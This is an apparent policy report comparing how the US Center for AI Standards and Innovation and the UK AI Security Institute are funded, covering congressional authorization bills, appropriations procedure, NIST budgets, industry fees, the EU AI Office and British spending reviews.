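The most generous proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes $100 million a year for CAISI, which would exceed the UK AISI's current budget. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft in June. It would also block many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats objected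 to that provision, while Republicans warned that the draft's rules for developers could slow innovation. CAISI's funding depended on the outcome of this dispute, though it was a minor part of it.

Obernolte has since introduced parts of the draft as separate bills. The FRONTIER Act of July 23 covers audits and transparency reports for leading AI developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The part on CAISI is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which he introduced on June 18 with cosponsors from both parties. There is no sign that he and Trahan have introduced the whole draft.

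The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 a week later by 29 votes to 0. The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its acronym. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported. He hoped to have a better figure before the bill reached the House floor.

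In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but he did not want the sum to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts, again because nobody knew the right number.

According to the House Science Committee, members adopted amendments that added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. They left the $20 million unchanged.

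That figure is lower than the roughly $27 million the administration had already requested for CAISI for FY2027. Legislators can treat an authorized amount as a ceiling in floor debate, so the current bill could give opponents of the larger request a new argument.

The committee also approved a new version of the CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to 0.

Progress then seems to have stopped. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on H.R. 9363 after the June vote. In mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected soon, according to *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. On October 7, Senator Maria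 Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate bill, was still publishing principles for a federal role in AI testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will expire, as the 2024 bills did, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Do appropriators need an authorization?

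A single House member can object to unauthorized spending in a bill by raising a point of order. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the item drops out of the bill without a vote on its merits, even if most members support it.

House leaders usually prevent this. Before a spending bill reaches the floor, the Rules Committee writes a resolution that sets the terms of debate and often waives the rule for everything already in the bill. The House adopts the resolution by simple majority. The waiver generally does not cover amendments that members offer later, so a program without an authorization is safest if the Appropriations Committee includes its funding in the bill from the start.

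The Senate rule has wide exceptions. It allows amendments that the Appropriations Committee proposes and amounts that the president has formally requested. The FY2027 request for CAISI would fall under the second exception. Senators can also waive the rule by unanimous consent.

These rules have hardly mattered for CAISI. They apply to the text of a bill, which does not mention the center's $10 million, so a House member could not use them to strike the money.

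The rules do little to stop Congress from funding programs whose authorizations have expired. By 2024, funding for these programs had risen to $516 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The largest is medical care for veterans, which still receives more than $100 billion a year although its authorization expired in 1998.

Most such programs once had an authorization and have large constituencies, so they do not show that a new and little-known center like CAISI could do as well. CAISI's own history is more relevant, because Congress first funded it within five months of its creation.

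### NIST before and after the CHIPS and Science Act

NIST is a fairer test of whether authorizations raise budgets, because it has had long periods both with and without an authorization. Its authorization of appropriations expired after FY2013, and Congress did not pass another until the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In between, NIST's main research account still grew from about $651 million in FY2014 to about $850 million in FY2022.

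The 2022 act then authorized increases of about 7% a year for NIST's laboratory work. The appropriations below exclude the outside projects that members of Congress chose, and all figures are rounded.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NIST's laboratory work | Appropriated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $980 million | $890 million | $90 million |
| 2024 | $1,050 million | $857 million | $190 million |
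| 2025 | $1,120 million | $857 million | $260 million |
| 2026 | $1,200 million | $844 million | $360 million |
| 2027 | $1,280 million | Undecided; president requested $729 million | Undecided |

By FY2026, NIST's laboratories were receiving about 70% of the authorized amount, and less than they had received in FY2023. In 2023, Congress and President Biden had agreed to limit total spending for two years, which tightened the budgets of most domestic agencies. The new authorization did not protect NIST from this.

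In both FY2024 and FY2026, Congress gave the research account more than the act had authorized for laboratory work, but much of that money went to projects that members chose in their own states and districts. A lack of money therefore does not fully explain the shortfall. CAISI would face the same competition for funds even if it had a statute.

### Bodies with a statute and little money

Congress sometimes creates a body by law and gives it no budget. The defense act of December 2025 established a committee in the Defense Department to plan for advanced AI, including systems that approach human abilities across most tasks. Its duties include assessing rivals' AI and estimating what resources the military will need, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*.

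LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the act gave this committee no dedicated staff or budget. The committee has to meet only once every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, so it might meet just three or four times before the report is due. Senior officials can probably do that much alongside their regular jobs, but a testing center cannot operate without its own staff and budget.

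The Minority Business Development Agency, which like CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, is a closer parallel. It grew out of an executive order President Nixon signed in 1969 and operated on annual appropriations without a founding statute for more than 50 years. Congress passed one in November 2021 and authorized $110 million a year through FY2025.

The agency's appropriation rose from $48 million in FY2021 to $70 million in FY2023, which is some of the best evidence that a founding law can help. But the Biden administration also wanted a larger agency, and the same political support probably produced both the statute and the money. Even at its peak, the appropriation was less than two-thirds of the authorized amount.

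The increase did not last. Congress appropriated $50 million for FY2026, and the Trump administration requested $3.5 million for FY2027 to close the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The same budget would close the Economic Development Administration, the Legal Services Corporation and the Marine Mammal Commission, all of which have founding statutes. It includes nothing for NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which Congress established in 1988. Meanwhile, CAISI, which has no founding statute, was in line for an increase of about $16 million.

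In this budget, the president's priorities mattered more than a program's legal status. Congress may still reject the proposed closures, and a different president could reverse those priorities and propose cutting CAISI.

### Fees from industry

Some agencies depend less on annual funding decisions because the companies they oversee pay for much of their work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known example. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay a fee when they ask the FDA to approve a new medicine. The fee is now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. Companies also pay yearly fees for products already on the market. Fees from all the industries the FDA regulates now provide nearly half of its budget.

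Congress kept some control over the FDA's drug fees. The agency can collect and spend them only as far as appropriations acts allow, and only if Congress keeps general funding for drug review above a minimum level. The minimum is meant to stop lawmakers from replacing public money with fees. The fee law also expires every five years, which gives Congress a regular chance to change it. The current version runs until September 2027.

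Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. Critics object that this lets companies help set the terms of their own regulation. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA researchers disputed the analysis. Supporters reply that fees paid for more reviewers and made new treatments available sooner.

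The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some activities Congress excludes. Each operating power reactor pays roughly $5 million a year, and companies pay by the hour for reviews of their applications. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, but the fees repay the Treasury, so a larger budget costs taxpayers little.

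Funding a regulator through fees creates different problems. When reactors close, the remaining ones have to cover more of the commission's fixed costs, so in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for each reactor. High hourly charges can also discourage small companies with new designs, and a 2024 law reduced the rates for advanced reactors. Some critics worry that a regulator whose income depends on nuclear power has a reason to keep the industry healthy. Fees also don't protect the commission from the president, who dismissed one of its members in June 2025.

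CAISI would be hard to fund through industry fees at present. Drug companies and reactor operators pay fees because they cannot do business without approval. AI companies submit models to CAISI voluntarily, so a large fee would give them a reason to stop. Congress would probably have to make testing mandatory first, but H.R. 9363 would give CAISI no regulatory powers.

Another difficulty is that there are few leading AI developers. If five companies shared a $100 million budget equally, losing one would cut CAISI's income by $20 million. A compulsory charge on all large developers, whether or not CAISI tested their models, would reduce its dependence on any one company and mean that no company was paying for a particular result.

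### Money outside annual appropriations

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has the strongest formal protection from the appropriations committees, because Congress does not vote on its money each year. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police lenders. Each year its director asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal limit, and the Fed has to provide it.

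Opponents argued that this violated the Appropriations Clause, because the bureau could fund itself indefinitely without returning to Congress. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, seven to two. It held that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes it may serve. The Constitution does not require Congress to renew that law every year.

The ruling settled the legal question but left the complaint about accountability unresolved. The appropriations committees cannot use the bureau's budget to correct its conduct, so its critics in Congress can change that conduct only by passing a law. Supporters see this as the purpose of the design, since financial companies lobby the committees heavily.

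The bureau was still vulnerable. In February 2025, its acting director, Russell Vought, who also runs the president's budget office, told the Fed that it needed no new money for the next quarter. The funding arrangement, which protects the bureau from Congress in most years, gave great power to a director who wanted to shrink it. In July, Congress reduced the limit on the bureau's funding from 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%.

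CAISI needs independent funding less than a body that punishes powerful companies does, because Congress has so far been fairly friendly to it. Independent funding would protect it if Congress later became less friendly. But if a center's leaders report informally to the White House, they could also underfund it, and the appropriations committees would then have less power to intervene.

### The EU AI Office

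The European Union's AI Office also began with an executive decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, created the office inside one of its own departments in January 2024. The AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI and now gives the office most of its work, did not enter into force until August of that year.

Like NIST, the Commission started with money it already had. Reports at the time put the office's initial budget at about €46.5 million, mostly moved from existing programs. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, and the office had more than 125 by 2025. CAISI's $10 million would pay for perhaps 20 positions. However, the EU office also promotes AI research and helps businesses adopt AI, and only one of its units specializes in the safety of advanced models. In 2025 the Commission also sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety over several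 years.

The Commission's decision is weak evidence that executive action can secure a good budget without a statute. Negotiators had already reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so the Commission was preparing for duties it expected to receive. CAISI began with no comparable law on the way.

The AI Act makes the office harder to neglect. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal obligations since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU cannot properly enforce the Act if the office has too few experts, whereas an understaffed CAISI can publish fewer reports, as it has done, without breaching any statute.

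This suggests that the kind of law affects funding. A statute that requires the government to decide something, such as whether a model meets a legal standard, creates work that appropriators find hard to ignore. H.R. 9363 would create a voluntary testing program, which could be scaled down to match whatever money Congress provides. Even compulsory duties don't guarantee enough staff, and the office's enforcement powers are too new to judge how well it can use them.

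### What a founding law would change

A founding law would make CAISI's legal status more secure, but not necessarily permanent. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would end the section establishing the center five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, that section would expire in December 2031, about two months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. Lieu's bill would last six years. Congress could extend either one, or keep funding the center after its statute expired.

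The law would also set duties that are now largely up to the commerce secretary. CAISI would have to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and compare US progress with that of rival countries. It would also have to offer developers voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests. The center would have to be part of NIST, so the White House could no longer formally take it over without an act of Congress. But its director could send assessments straight to White House offices, and the bill would not prevent the informal reporting that began in fall 2026.

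The bill would let CAISI's director decide whether to resume publishing evaluations. The center would need a company's consent to release information the company had provided, and its publications would have to follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable. Lieu's bill goes further on independence by requiring a confidential way for staff and outsiders to report breaches of scientific integrity.

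Both bills require an annual report to Congress that includes CAISI's budget. With separate figures for the center, appropriators could see whether it was using its money before deciding how much more to give it.

The most immediate practical gain from H.R. 9363 may be in hiring. The bill would let the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president, close to $300,000 a year, which is roughly twice the typical salary in NIST's FY2027 request for the center. Better pay would help if trouble recruiting is part of the reason NIST has unspent AI money, but 15 experts at the maximum salary would cost about $4.5 million before benefits, nearly half of CAISI's current budget. NIST's existing special hiring power also expires in 2027 unless Congress extends it.

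A founding law would make CAISI harder to abolish. CAISI outlasted the Biden administration without a statute, as MeriTalk noted, but it did so because the new administration found a use for it. A commerce secretary who had no use for it could probably have moved its staff to other NIST programs after notifying the appropriations committees.

A founding law helped protect the Minority Business Development Agency from cuts ordered by the president. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to shrink to the minimum the law required, and the Commerce Department removed most of its staff from their jobs. A group of states sued, and in May a federal judge blocked the cuts, largely because a president cannot dismantle by order an agency that Congress has established and funded. Without a founding law, the states would have had a much weaker case. The ruling protected the agency's staff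 and programs, but they still needed the $50 million Congress appropriated for the following year.

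## How the UK pays for its AI Security Institute

The UK AISI has no founding law either, but its budget is about eight times CAISI's. In Britain, the ministers who create a body usually also control its funding.

### From £100 million to £60 million a year

In April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 budget each year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The paper argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run some national security tests because the testers need very sensitive information.

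The £100 million was start-up money, so the £66 million for 2025/26 is a better baseline for later yearly budgets (the British financial year runs from April to March). In June 2025 the government set budgets for several years ahead, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), then the institute's parent department, published the yearly figures of £60 million for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

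This plan was a 9% cut followed by a freeze. In a footnote, the department said the money would "maintain current operations", but inflation makes that difficult. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, 16% less than the institute had that year. At 3% inflation, the loss would be 19%. The institute also has to test more capable models every year, so the same operations may cost more even without inflation.

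DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. Within it, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which pays for high-risk projects, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million. Parliament founded that agency by statute in 2022, so a supporter of founding laws could cite the increase as evidence that they help secure funding. But the UK Space Agency has no founding statute, and its budget was also due to rise, from £668 million to £720 million, roughly in line with 2% inflation. The allocations are weak evidence either way because the bodies do such different work.

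### The October 2026 increase

The plan to freeze the institute's funding lasted about a year. On October 24, 2026, four days before the annual Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had put pressure on governments to act.

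It is unclear which years the £120 million covers. If ministers spread it over the last three years of the plan, the institute would have £100 million a year from 2027/28. If some of it arrives in 2026/27, the average over the four years would be £90 million. Both figures are well above the £66 million for 2025/26, even after inflation.

The same package included £70 million for a center that will use AI to find software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The British government announced the center's task and funding together, whereas Treasury and CISA had to build Gold Eagle, an American clearinghouse with a similar purpose, from existing funds.

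Another £100 million will pay for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the lab is separate from the institute that tests those companies' models, the credits pose less risk of a conflict of interest.

### Spending reviews and Supply Estimates

In a spending review, the Treasury negotiates with each department and sets limits on its spending for several years. The UK government called the 2025 review its first "zero-based" one in nearly 18 years, meaning departments had to justify existing spending as well as increases. The review set limits for three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment. Research counts as investment, so the institute's plan runs to 2029/30.

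A plan of this length makes it easier to hire people and sign long contracts. In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), CaSE, which campaigns for research funding, welcomed the first multi-year budget since 2022 for this reason. CAISI's managers, by contrast, can rarely be sure of their budget more than a year ahead.

Parliament still has to authorize the money each year. The government presents its Main Estimates in the spring, and Parliament normally approves them by the summer break. Departments can revise the totals through Supplementary Estimates early in the next calendar year. Parliament votes on a few large figures for each department, including day-to-day spending, investment and the cash the department will need, as DSIT explained in its memorandum for 2025/26.

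For 2026/27, DSIT asked for £918 million for day-to-day spending and £15.2 billion for investment. The institute's £60 million was less than 0.4% of the combined total. Members of Parliament could not vote on the institute's budget separately.

Only ministers can propose new spending, so the House of Commons can reduce or reject an Estimate, the government's formal request for money, but cannot increase it. The Commons almost never reduces or rejects one, because the governing party usually has a majority and a defeat over money would threaten the government's survival. The usual example of a refusal is from 1919, when the Commons declined to pay for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

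| Step | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a budget | Ministers and the Treasury agree on limits for several years | NIST, Commerce and the president's budget office prepare a request every year |
| Changing the proposal | The Commons can cut or reject a department's total but not raise it | Congress can raise, cut or ignore the request |
| Voting | Parliament approves totals for the whole department | Congress passes an act with a sum for NIST's research account; the explanatory statement sets CAISI's ceiling |
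| Starting a year without a final budget | Parliament votes an advance for the first months | Congress passes a continuing resolution, or the government partly shuts down |
| Paying for a new task during the year | Ministers move money within the department or ask for more in the Supplementary Estimates | NIST uses existing funds, reprograms money or waits for Congress |

If a new task cannot wait for Parliament's next vote on funding, the Treasury can lend a department money from the Contingencies Fund, a reserve authorized by law. The department repays the loan once Parliament approves the money. NIST has no similar reserve, and the Antideficiency Act bars it from spending money it only expects to receive.

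These differences made it easier for British ministers to fund the institute generously, but did not require them to. The same process produced both the 2025 freeze and the 2026 increase. Congress was not especially slow to fund CAISI, either. The two countries differed more in the amount of funding than in its speed, and in Britain the amount depended on how much ministers wanted to spend.

### A unit inside a department

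In 2025 the institute was a directorate of DSIT, an internal division of the department rather than a separate legal body. Its staff are civil servants. Parliament does not appear to have passed a law since then to establish it.

Descriptions of the institute's future differ because ministers have changed their plans. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make AI companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organization with some independence from ministers. The government repeatedly delayed the bill. In May 2025, a member of the public started a petition to give the institute statutory powers over model testing. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures, which suggests few voters were pressing for the change.

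In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to abolish DSIT and distribute its work among other departments, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) reports that responsibility for the institute moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. On November 30, the web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), still placed the institute within DSIT. The page may have been out of date, or the transfer may have been incomplete.

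A law is still possible. In October the minister for AI, Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". But the next month, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham offered companies the institute's evaluations without requiring them. The only bill he promised in that announcement was on cybersecurity.

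#### The 1932 convention

Britain has a rule similar in purpose to the Russell Amendment. In 1932 the Treasury agreed with the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, that a specific statute should normally authorise a department's continuing functions. A department needs only the yearly vote of money for its ordinary running, such as employing staff and buying services, and for services that are very cheap or last no more than two years.

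The institute costs too much and has run for too long to qualify as a cheap or temporary service. It probably complies anyway, because the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets ministers spend public money on scientific research. Much of the institute's other work, such as advising ministers, is ordinary departmental business. CAISI's legal position is similar, since it relies on NIST's general statutes.

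The move out of DSIT did not necessarily change this. The 1965 act gives its power to "the Secretary of State", and British law generally lets any minister with that title use such a power. The new office has such a minister, First Secretary of State Louise Haigh.

The convention would matter more if ministers wanted the institute to compel companies to submit their models, but they would need a new law for that in any case. The convention is also an agreement between the Treasury and Parliament, so a breach would bring criticism from the committee, whereas spending in breach of the Russell Amendment is illegal.

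### Checking the one-eighth figure

The Associated Press report carried by ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which is correct for 2026/27. At $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' conversion of the October increase, £60 million is about $80 million. But the ratio changes considerably depending on what each figure includes.

| What the comparison covers | UK | US | Ratio |
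|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budgets in 2026 | $80 million | $10 million | 8 to 1 |
| The same, without UK grants to outside researchers | At least $60 million | $10 million | At least 6 to 1 |
| With the UK increase, if it covers three years | $134 million | $10 million | 13 to 1 |
| With the UK increase and CAISI's full FY2027 request | $134 million | $27 million | 5 to 1 |
| UK AISI and all of NIST's AI work | $80 million | $56 million | 1.4 to 1 |

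The comparison with all of NIST's AI work overstates US spending relative to Britain's. Much of that $56 million pays for measurement research and technical standards, and in Britain other bodies fund some of this work from their own budgets. Still, the US government spends much more on trustworthy AI than CAISI's budget alone.

The AI Security Institute pays outside researchers as well as its own staff, and reports more than £15 million in grant funding, apparently over several years. Subtracting all £15 million from one year's budget therefore probably removes too much, but still leaves £45 million ($60 million). One program, the Challenge Fund, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply, so some of the money may have gone to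 American teams. CAISI also pays for outside research, so subtracting grants only from the British budget makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The UK pays for public supercomputers through separate budgets, and the government promised the institute priority access to them when the institute was founded. The £60 million therefore understates the resources the institute can use. DSIT launched one of these machines, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and the 2025 spending review funded a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing. CAISI may get similar help from the Energy Department, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but neither government has published the value of the computing its body receives.

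In his October speech, Narayan said the institute had "over a hundred" technical experts. CAISI's $10 million would support perhaps 17 to 21 positions, so the gap in staff is probably around five to one, smaller than the gap in funding. The British budget is up to $800,000 per technical expert, compared with roughly $500,000 per position at CAISI, but it also pays for grants and other staff.

The institute's job advertisements have offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 ($87,000 to $194,000). NIST budgeted $144,000 or $169,000 for nearly all of CAISI's proposed new positions. The best-paid British experts therefore earn somewhat more, although technical salaries are generally lower in Britain. The institute raised its pay by adding a special allowance to normal civil service salaries, which did not require an act of Parliament. CAISI's supporters are seeking higher pay through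 a House bill, H.R. 9363.

The US economy is more than seven times as large as Britain's, so the US could afford an institute the size of the British one. As a share of national income, the UK spends about 60 times as much on its institute as the US spends on CAISI. That ratio overstates the practical difference, because testing a model costs about the same in either country.

### What ministers can undo

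The flexibility that helped to create the institute also makes its budget less secure. DSIT warned readers to treat its published figures as "a guide" and reserved the right to move money from programs that underspend or disappoint to promising ones. Ministers could have cut the institute's budget to £40 million and spent the rest on another research program without a vote in Parliament.

Governments sometimes abandon such plans. In August 2024, a month after winning power, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said their predecessors had never set the money aside. Labour revived the Edinburgh project the following June with up to £750 million. The AI institute kept its funding throughout, but researchers who had planned to use the supercomputer were delayed by most of a year.

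Ministers can also change what the institute does. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it, gave more weight to national security and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, changes DSIT (2025) called a "reset". Kyle explained the change to Parliament ten days later in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The Trump administration similarly gave CAISI a new name and mission that June.

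Moving an organization between departments is easier in Britain than in the United States. In April 2026, then Prime Minister Starmer announced in a written statement that the Cabinet Office had taken over a national security fund from the Foreign Office, along with the "associated funding" (Starmer 2026). The transfer was worth about £580 million. A US president would need legal authority from Congress to move money between departments this way.

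The breakup of DSIT shows the downside of such freedom. Two weeks after the announcement, a Commons committee complained that it had seen no detailed statement and that civil servants did not know where they would work, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned of uncertainty and a loss of focus, noting that DSIT had only just recovered from its previous reorganization. The AI Security Institute may have suffered less than other teams because it kept its own leaders and is now part of the prime minister's office.

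That position exposes the institute to the same risk of political pressure that CAISI faces. So far Burnham has wanted the institute's warnings to be public. On November 30, he asked it to publish its letter to him about the growing risks of AI, while CAISI's evaluations remained unpublished.

If a prime minister turned against the institute, few people with power over its budget would defend it. In the United States, the House proposed far more for NIST for FY2027 than the president had requested. The Commons could not do the same for the institute, because it cannot add money to an Estimate. But Congress protects CAISI itself less than this suggests, because it has set no minimum funding for the center.

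Ministers will next review the institute's long-term funding in the spending review, which HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed is due in 2027. They could then extend the October increase beyond 2029/30 or reconsider the plans for earlier years.

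## Who supports and who resists the money

Open opposition to CAISI's budget is hard to find in Congress. But the center is funded through a large spending bill, and other programs in that bill have more determined defenders. When the House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 version of the bill in May 2026, neither party's summary mentioned CAISI.

### One bill for police, space and science

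Each chamber's appropriations committee divides an overall sum among 12 subcommittees, which each write one spending bill. NIST shares its bill with the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Once a subcommittee has its share, a member who wants more for one program usually has to find an equal cut elsewhere in the bill. Republicans gave the lack of offsetting cuts as one reason for rejecting Democratic amendments in May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

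The figures below come mainly from the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

| Agency | FY2026 | House committee, May 2026 | Senate draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | $24.4 billion | $24.4 billion | $24.9 billion |
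| FBI | $10.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $11.5 billion |
| NSF | $8.8 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service | $6.2 billion | $5.9 billion | $6.2 billion |
| NIST | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Census Bureau | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls | $235 million | $450 million | $414 million |

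The House committee put the total for its bill at $77.3 billion, and the Senate committee put the total for its draft at $81.1 billion. These totals may not be strictly comparable, since House Democrats count the same House bill as $80 billion.

Some competing costs are hard to refuse. The Constitution requires a census every ten years, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites that duty to justify a large increase for the Census Bureau. The committee also says it is balancing priorities with "limited resources".

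Spending restraint is a weak reason to refuse CAISI in particular. The $16 million increase that the administration requested for the center is about 0.02% of the House bill. The same bill would give the Bureau of Industry and Security an extra $215 million, 13 times as much, partly to keep advanced American technology away from China. But supporters of almost any program can say their request is small, and small requests can add up. The House bill's 1,226 local projects average about $877,000 each and together cost more than $1 billion.

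### Projects for home districts

Individual members of Congress choose these local projects, often called earmarks. NIST's FY2026 budget included $405.3 million for such research projects and $257.9 million for construction, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The total, $663.2 million, was about 66 times CAISI's ceiling for the year.

A member of Congress who obtains $2 million for a university laboratory can announce the grant at home, visit the building and mention it in the next campaign. CAISI's tests may protect the whole country, but they give no member a local reason to fight for the center's funding.

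Member-chosen projects can also make NIST look richer than it is. In January 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "a major increase" in NIST's budget, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion (MacKenzie, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*). These projects made up about 96% of that increase.

It is less clear that these earmarked projects take money from CAISI. For FY2027, the House committee included $274.6 million for projects at NIST, $388.6 million less than the year before. If earmarks had been taking money from the agency's other work, some of the savings should have gone to that work. CAISI's ceiling rose by $5 million, but funding for NIST's own research fell by $119 million. This test is imperfect because the committee also had less to spend overall. Still, the projects are better evidence of members' priorities than of why CAISI's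 budget is small.

### The House bill

The House subcommittee approved its FY2027 bill on April 30, 2026, and the full committee approved it on May 13 in a party-line vote of 32 to 28. The disputes had little to do with AI. According to E&E News' *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts*, Republicans rejected Democratic amendments on canceled offshore wind projects, disaster aid and the redevelopment of Alcatraz Island. None of the seven adopted amendments appears to concern AI.

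Such votes are a poor guide to the final result. The FY2026 bill cleared the same committee by 34 votes to 28, but the compromise version passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

In the report on its bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) set aside "up to" $15 million for CAISI. This is 50% more than the FY2026 ceiling but $12 million less than the administration's request. The committee may have changed the figure slightly before the vote, because it adopted technical amendments to the report.

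The committee told NIST to use part of the $15 million for CAISI on grants for AI chip security and ways to verify a chip's location, which would leave less for testing models. Location checks could help the government detect smuggling, so this work supports export controls more than model testing. The committee did not set an amount for the grants. If NIST spent $3 million on them, CAISI would have $12 million for everything else, only $2 million more than its current ceiling.

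The president's support helped CAISI less than it helped some other programs. The committee gave the Bureau of Industry and Security the full $450 million the administration wanted and a new anti-fraud division at the Justice Department its full $30 million, but it gave CAISI less than a third of its requested increase. Appropriators' known figures for CAISI range from the Senate's $6 million for FY2026 to the House's $15 million for FY2027, and have varied much less than presidents' requests.

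The committee also gave NIST several AI tasks without separate funding. NIST would have 180 days to write a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use and to publish guidance on the risks of open-source models. It would also have to provide AI resources for small businesses and update them at least every two years. Congress, like presidents, can therefore assign work to NIST without new money.

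#### Where the extra money for NIST went

The House figure for NIST is $446 million above the president's request, which seems to show strong support for the agency, but the details are less encouraging for its scientists.

| Part of NIST's budget | FY2026 | President's FY2027 request | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research and services | $843.9 million | $729.2 million | $725.4 million |
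| Research projects chosen by members | $405.3 million | None | $274.6 million |
| Manufacturing programs | $212.0 million | $37.0 million | $212.0 million |
| NIST's own construction and repairs | $128.0 million | $87.8 million | $87.8 million |
| Construction projects chosen by members | $257.9 million | None | None listed |

Local projects and manufacturing programs account for the entire difference. The House committee provided about $4 million less for NIST's own research than the president had requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The committee also accepted the president's cut to construction and repairs, despite the poor state of NIST's buildings.

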